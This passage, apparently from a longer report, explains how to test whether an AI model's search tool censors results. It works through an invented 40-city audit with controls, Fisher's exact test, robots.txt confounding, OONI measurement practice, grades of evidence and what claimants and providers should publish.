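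Scarso and colleagues included two control statements, one that evolutionary biologists accept and one that they reject. Every model rated the first near 100 and the second near 0. This made it unlikely that the disagreement over the ethnonationalist claim arose because some models were bad at rating scientific statements in general. A test of search results can use control queries for a similar purpose.

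### An invented test with 40 queries

Suppose a user believes that an assistant's search tool hides reports of police misconduct. A tester lists 40 cities of similar size in one country and randomly divides them into two groups of 20. The tester searches for each city's name with "police misconduct" for the first group and with "police recruitment" for the second, which is the control group.

The two kinds of query should be as similar as possible. If the control queries were about cake recipes, a difference in results might only mean that news sites block AI crawlers more often than recipe sites do. Search results for local news also depend more on the user's location than results for recipes do.

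The tester runs each query three times in the public search engine that uses the same index as the model's search tool, and picks the highest-ranked news article that appears in the top ten all three times. The tester then has the model search for exactly the same words three times through the API and checks the pages the tool returns. The article counts as missing if it is absent from all three sets of tool results.

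An article is less likely to be missing from all three searches by chance than from just one. If each search had a 30% chance of leaving out a given article, and the searches were independent, all three would leave it out 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

The results are as follows:

| Query | Article missing | Article returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police misconduct | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Police recruitment | 5 | 15 | 20 |

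If the subject of the query made no difference, the same 19 articles would have gone missing whichever group their cities were in. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a random division of the 40 cities would then split the missing articles at least as unevenly as 14 to 5, in either direction. This would happen about once in 100 divisions, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.01.

The tester therefore has fairly good evidence that the tool is more likely to miss articles about police misconduct than articles about police recruitment. The p-value measures how unusual the results would be if the subject made no difference. It doesn't mean there is a 99% chance of censorship, and it can't show why the subject makes a difference.

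Several things could produce this table. Articles about misconduct may come from large newspapers that block AI crawlers, while articles about recruitment may come from small local papers that don't. The tool may prefer official websites when a query mentions the police. Someone may also have told it to leave out criticism of the police. Telling these explanations apart takes further tests.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. The tool missed 70% of the misconduct articles and 25% of the recruitment articles, a gap of 45 percentage points. With only 20 queries in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 66 points.

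The tool also missed five recruitment articles. If it missed misconduct articles at the same rate for ordinary reasons, about five of the 14 missing misconduct articles would have been missing anyway, and the test can't show which five. A journalist whose article is among the 14 therefore can't use this result to prove that someone suppressed it.

The tester should count each query once, however many times it was repeated. Three searches for the same city aren't independent, because whatever hides an article in one will probably hide it in the others. Treating the 120 searches as separate queries would make the p-value far too small.

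### Choosing the queries before seeing the results

The p-value of 0.01 is valid only if the tester chose the queries before seeing what the tool returned. Suppose the tool misses 25% of articles on every subject. A tester who tries 100 queries about police misconduct will find about 25 articles missing. If the tester then reports only 14 of those and six that the tool returned, the table will show 14 missing out of 20, just as above. Every search in the table would be genuine, but the difference would come entirely from how the tester selected them.

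A tester can also mislead readers by accident, for example by trying police misconduct, then corruption, then vaccines, and reporting only the subject that gives a striking result. With 20 independent subjects and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. The tester should report every subject tried, including those that showed no difference.

Researchers can avoid choosing convenient queries by taking them from an existing list. Hannák and colleagues used Google's published list of popular searches from 2011 and a list of popular health topics from the website WebMD. The shopping audit used questions that other people had asked chatbots. Encarnación and colleagues drew their queries at random from each category of two published tests.

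Testers should also fix the number of queries in advance, because otherwise they can keep adding queries until the difference looks convincing. Encarnación and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference in accuracy. A test with twenty queries in each group can reliably detect only a very large difference, so finding nothing doesn't rule out a smaller one. If the tool normally misses 25% of articles, it would have to miss roughly 70% to 75% of the sensitive ones for a test of this size to have a good chance of detecting the problem.

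Before the first search, the tester can write down the queries, the number of repeats, the rule for choosing each article and the definition of "missing", and post the plan somewhere that records the date. The plan should also cover failures. For example, if the model changes the wording of a query, the tester might rerun it up to three times before excluding that city. Deciding this after seeing the results would let the tester exclude the cities that didn't fit.

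People usually share a screenshot of a missing result because it looks suspicious, so the query in it can't count as part of the test, but it can suggest what to test. If the screenshot shows a search about police misconduct in one city, the tester can run the same search for 40 other cities.

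## What evidence would establish censorship?

In the invented test with 40 cities, the tool missed 14 of 20 articles about police misconduct and five of 20 about police recruitment, but the test didn't identify the cause of the difference. To show that someone is censoring the results, the tester has to rule out the ordinary explanations, which is possible because each would cause different pages to go missing.

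### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What goes missing | Test | Result that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale copy | New pages and recent changes, on every subject | Repeat the search after some days | The page or the change appears |
| Truncation | The ends of long pages, on every subject | Request the exact address and ask for the last paragraph | The beginning arrives and the end doesn't |
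| Website blocking | One publisher's pages, on every subject | Swap the publisher: look for the same story on a site that admits the crawler | The other site's story appears |
| Domain filter | A whole website, on every subject, even if it admits the crawler | Use another tool, or the same tool without the filter | The website appears |
| Topic censorship | Pages on one subject, from many publishers, even when the user rewords the query | Swap the topic: look for neutral articles on the same websites | The neutral articles appear and the sensitive ones don't |

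The tester should first confirm that the page is missing from the tool result and not just from the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar check on what a model writes. The researchers compared the questions they gave DeepSeek with its displayed reasoning and final answers, and found that the reasoning could contain information the answer left out.

Suppose a tester finds that a search tool returns a newspaper's article about a prison's new library but not its article about a riot there. The newspaper therefore doesn't block the tool completely, and no filter excludes the whole website. The tester then searches for reports of the riot in five other newspapers that allow the tool's crawler, and those are missing too. If the results are the same a week later, topic censorship is a serious possibility.

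Ranking could still produce the same pattern, for example if the search engine ranks official websites higher for queries about prisons. If ranking is the cause, searching for each article's exact title should return it.

Rewording the query can also mislead the tester. A filter based on page content will remove the riot reports whether the query is "prison riot" or "disturbance at the jail". A filter triggered by words in the query, as many Chinese search rules are, may let the reports through for the second wording, and the tester might then wrongly conclude that ranking hid them the first time. Keyword rules also tend to affect unrelated pages, as Bing's rule about Xi Jinping's surname affected results about an actress. So the tester can add the suspect word to a harmless query and see whether those results disappear too.

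Repeating the search from another country can help identify a local rule, such as a legal removal, but identical results don't rule out censorship. Of the eight platforms in Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023), only Bing limited its censorship to users in mainland China.

Trying another assistant only once is a weak test. In the shopping audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the ChatGPT and Gemini websites shared an average of 5.4% of the domains they displayed for the same question, and 76.7% of comparisons had no domain in common. It is therefore ordinary for a newspaper to appear in one assistant's sources but not in the other's.

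### Splitting the 40 queries by crawler blocking

The tester now checks whether the robots.txt file on each of the 40 articles' websites blocks the tool's crawler. A website can sometimes opt out of an AI product and still appear in public search results, as publishers can with Gemini and Google Search.

| Query | Missing on blocking sites | Missing on open sites | Missing in total |
|---|---|---|---|
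| Police misconduct | 13 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Police recruitment | 3 of 3 | 2 of 17 | 5 of 20 |
| Both | 16 of 17 | 3 of 23 | 19 of 40 |

Fourteen of the 20 misconduct articles were on sites that block the crawler, compared with three of the 20 recruitment articles.

The tester can calculate how much of the gap this explains. Across both subjects, the tool missed 16 of 17 articles on blocking sites and three of 23 on open sites. If those rates were the same for both subjects, the expected numbers of missing articles would be:

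```
Misconduct:   14 × 16/17 +  6 × 3/23 = 14.0
Recruitment:   3 × 16/17 + 17 × 3/23 =  5.0
```

The tester found 14 and five, so blocking is enough to explain the gap. A journalist whose article about misconduct is missing from the results should check the newspaper's robots.txt file before accusing the AI company of censorship.

These results don't rule out a filter. The 14 misconduct articles on blocking sites are little help, since most would probably be missing with or without one. Among open sites, the tool missed one of six misconduct articles (17%) and two of 17 recruitment articles (12%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a misconduct rate 21 percentage points lower than the recruitment rate to one 45 points higher. If a filter gave each misconduct article on an open site a 30% chance of going missing, the tester would still find no more than one of the six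 missing about 42% of the time.

The control group also has only three articles on blocking sites, which is weak evidence that articles from those sites go missing regardless of subject. The tester can check this better by searching for recruitment stories on the 14 blocking sites that carried the misconduct articles. If those stories are missing too, the misconduct articles probably aren't missing because of their subject.

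A follow-up test could use only open sites. The tester would need about 90 articles on each subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 30%, and should specify the split and the queries in advance.

Researchers who measure internet censorship have made the same mistake with website blocking. *Advancing the Art of Censorship Data Analysis* (Sundara Raman, Virkud and colleagues, 2023) examined attempts on 11 April 2021 to look up the network addresses of 75 American government and military websites (.gov and .mil). The lookups gave the correct address 98.35% of the time from the United States and 36.06% of the time from China. However, 19.06% of the measurements from China failed with an error that earlier research had traced to American servers refusing Chinese requests. Some previous studies would have counted those failures as blocking by China.

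### How OONI separates a suspicion from a confirmed block

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) publishes free software that volunteers use to test whether their internet providers block websites. The software requests a page over the volunteer's connection and from a control network without censorship, then compares the responses. This is similar to comparing a model's search results with a user's, and OONI is careful about drawing conclusions from a difference.

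If the two results differ, OONI labels the measurement "anomalous". It uses "confirmed blocked" only when its software detects a known sign of censorship, such as the page an internet provider displays in place of a banned website. On 4 March 2022, for example, a request for BBC News through the Russian provider Rostelecom returned a page announcing the block. OONI warns that an anomaly may come from an unstable connection, a faulty server or a website that serves different content in different countries. It advises researchers to check whether the same failure keeps occurring on the same network, but says it has no fixed number of measurements that would be enough.

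Most real blocking stays in the "anomalous" category because many methods leave no sign that software can recognise. Similarly, an AI company could filter search results without leaving a label such as the `content_filter` in DeepSeek's traffic. A missing label makes a filter harder to prove, but it isn't evidence that no filter exists.

A confirmed block can still mislead people about who is responsible. One OONI measurement from Australia showed the BBC as "confirmed blocked" because the volunteer's computer was looking up web addresses through a Russian service that blocked the BBC. *Censored Planet* (2020), which introduced another measurement system, criticises earlier remote techniques because they couldn't distinguish a filter on one operator's network from a national policy. Similarly, a domain filter in one company's chatbot could look like a policy of the model's developer.

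The control can also be faulty. OONI once compared its measurements with results from Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Services such as Cloudflare treated Tor's connections differently, which produced many false alarms. OONI therefore switched to its own control server. A tester who uses a data centre for the "user's" side of a comparison could get false alarms for the same reason.

### Grades of evidence

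An accusation of censorship usually claims that the model's results differ from the user's, that the difference recurs in a pattern, and that someone intended it. Evidence can support one of these claims and leave the others open.

| Evidence | A difference exists | It is systematic | It is intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's statement | No, but it may be worth checking | No | No |
| One screenshot | Weakly | No | No |
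| A saved tool result with a matched user result | Yes, for that search | No | No |
| A repeated difference with controls | Yes | Yes, for the queries tested | No |
| Independent replication with causes tested | Yes | Strongly | Sometimes, if a deliberate rule is the only good explanation left |
| A filter list, internal record or company admission | Only together with search results | Often | Yes, though the motive may remain unclear |

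A model can't see who filtered its results, so its claim that they were censored is only a reason to investigate. A screenshot is somewhat better evidence because it shows what one person saw once. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) argue in *Auditing Algorithms* that a single strange result could have any number of causes, and that many harmful patterns show up only in a systematic investigation.

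If a tool result and a matched user result are both saved, other people can check the difference. Saving both at the time matters because the content that algorithms select keeps changing and soon disappears, as Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Auditing Algorithms*.

Controls show whether the difference in results depends on the subject of the search. Sandvig and colleagues borrow this idea from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers equivalent CVs under randomly assigned names, such as Emily and Lakisha. The test with 40 cities also used random assignment, but changing the subject changed which websites carried the articles, so even a controlled test can find a systematic difference that nobody intended.

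Research on Chinese search engines shows how much testing it can take to establish why results are missing. In 2006, Reporters Without Borders tried six keywords by hand, and Human Rights Watch tried 25 keywords and 25 web addresses. Citizen Lab criticises these early comparisons for assuming that the search engine with the most politically sensitive results was the least censored, when there could be other explanations. Its own researchers tested 60 keywords in 2008, but their method couldn't distinguish a censored search from one with nothing to find. In 2011, a team tested more than 45,000 keywords and suggested that search engines might keep lists of websites allowed to appear for censored queries. Citizen Lab confirmed in 2023 that such lists existed.

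Citizen Lab made a strong case for intent without a company's internal records by isolating the exact words that triggered each rule. Many were puns and insults about Xi Jinping, and an accident of ranking or crawling would be very unlikely to affect those particular words.

Sandvig and colleagues describe a case in which a company openly admitted favouring itself in its search results, which few companies are likely to do. American Airlines ran SABRE, a computer system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Regulators opened antitrust investigations, and the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights.

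If a newspaper is on a company's list of blocked websites, someone excluded it deliberately, but it still takes a saved search to show what users missed. Showing why the company blocked the newspaper may take other evidence, since the reason could be a paywall, malware or a legal dispute.

### Who has to prove it?

People who make an accusation usually have to support it, and there are good reasons to apply this rule to censorship claims. Search results differ constantly without anyone interfering, and a company can't investigate every screenshot on social media. It also can't easily prove that no employee, supplier or piece of software ever removed a page.

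Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some records private. Search logs contain users' questions, and a published list of spam rules would help spammers. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of Reddit, which published most of its code but kept a small part of its voting system secret to stop automated abuse.

Only the provider can look up what happened. To prove censorship, an outsider has to compare the results with those the tool would have returned without a filter, and only the provider might be able to produce those. Sundara Raman and colleagues name this as a basic difficulty in measuring internet censorship, because researchers can't reliably observe the traffic that would exist without interference. If claimants had to produce the provider's internal logs, the provider could defeat any accusation by keeping them private.

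Outside testing can also be legally risky. Sandvig and colleagues reported in 2014 that websites' terms often prohibited automated downloads, and that a lawyer had told one of the researchers such downloads were almost certainly illegal under American computer-crime law. They preferred audits in which volunteers or paid users run the searches. These audits are slower, but they record what real users see.

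It seems fair to divide the burden of proof according to what each side can check. A claimant can save both sets of results, repeat the search, include controls and test for website blocking. The provider has little obligation to respond to someone who has done none of this. If the results still differ after those checks, the provider should have to explain why, since the remaining evidence is in its logs. Refusing would make the accusation more credible but wouldn't prove it.

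An independent inspector could examine the records without making them public. Sandvig and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar, for trusted experts to hold companies' algorithms in confidence. They doubt that reading the code would reveal much, because a large search algorithm is too complicated and its behaviour depends on the data it receives. Their objection is weaker for a list of banned websites, which an inspector could simply read, than for a filter that uses an AI model to judge each page, which the inspector would have to test on real results.

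The SABRE case led American regulators to require, in 1984, that airline booking systems give anyone who asked the criteria they used to order flights and the weight of each one. A similar rule for AI search could require companies to disclose the subjects and websites they deliberately exclude, without making them reveal their whole ranking systems.

Regulators could also inspect these systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research organisation, examined technical methods for inspecting online platforms and found little agreement on what regulators should check or how. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) argues that outside audits have been crucial for detecting harms on social media but have serious limits, and considers how platforms could support them. In the EU, ChatGPT is also subject to independent audits because of its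 designation under the Digital Services Act. Çetin and colleagues note that this act focuses on services in operation, while the EU's AI Act focuses on safety before release, and that AI search fits neither neatly.

### What a denial has to contain

A company's statement that "we do not censor search results" is too vague to be strong evidence. It could be true of the AI developer even if a search supplier removed the page or an application builder blocked the website. It could also be true if the search results are unedited but the system prompt includes an instruction to ignore a source. A useful denial would specify which controls the company checked, such as system prompts, retrieval or filters on answers.

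The company should also give the query and date of the disputed search, and what the logs recorded for the missing page. It should say whether the supplier never returned the page or a filter removed it, and name the rule if a filter did. A denial that gives another cause should include enough detail for outsiders to test that explanation.

Google's response to the complaints about Trump searches in 2024 met part of this standard. Cercone and Swann report that Google gave examples of faulty search suggestions that people could check themselves, such as typing "vice president K", which produced no suggestions. Google also said that software automatically created labels such as "News about Harris - Donald Trump" from related news topics. The reporters' search for Kamala Harris brought up a box labelled "News about Elon Musk - Kamala Harris", which fits that explanation. However, Google began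 releasing fixes the day before it posted its account, so people who tried the examples may not have seen the fault. Saved results from before the fix would have made the explanation easier to check.

Meta said its assistant's answers about the shooting were not "the result of bias". It was denying a motive, and had already admitted to a deliberate block.

### Why finding no difference doesn't rule out a filter

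Comparing an assistant's search results with public results can miss a filter that affects both. If Brave removed a page from its index, the page would be missing from Brave's public results and from any assistant that relied on them, so the two lists could still match. A tester who suspects this needs a search engine with a different index, or the page's exact address.

The test could also miss a filter that applies only to one article, one country, one week or paid accounts. It could also miss one that works only some of the time, as the Chinese assistants' answer filters did.

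A sample with no missing pages also can't rule out a small effect. Suppose a tester searches for 60 randomly chosen articles on a sensitive subject and the tool returns all 60. The tester can be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than about 5% of such articles. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of articles, so with 300 articles it falls to about 1%. Neither test would detect a rule that blocks a single article outside the sample.

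Trying too hard to avoid false alarms can hide real censorship. Some researchers have treated every response from large hosting companies' servers as harmless because those servers behave in confusing ways. Sundara Raman and colleagues object that this shortcut would miss blocking in China, where internet providers sometimes answer requests for banned websites with addresses belonging to Facebook or Twitter. A tester who blames every missing article on robots.txt without reading the file would make a similar error.

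A tester who finds no filtering should therefore state the limits of the test, so readers know what it ruled out. For example, "The tool returned all 60 articles about police misconduct from open sites, using a British account in October 2026" is better than "We found no filter", which is too broad a conclusion from one test.

### What each side should publish

A claimant should publish:

- the plan, including the queries, the controls and the definition of "missing"
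- every saved result from both sides, with times, locations, account types and settings, including failed searches and those that showed no difference
- each website's robots.txt file from the day of the test
- the other explanations tested, with the results
- the raw data separately from the analysis, so that others can reanalyse it if the first interpretation turns out to be wrong

A provider should publish:

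- the search companies and indexes it uses, with the dates of any changes
- the kinds of page, website and subject it deliberately excludes, and who can add a rule
- a notice in the tool result when a filter has removed something, so that the model can tell the user
- for a well-documented complaint, what its records show about the disputed search, with users' private information removed
- the findings of an independent inspector, where it can't make the records public
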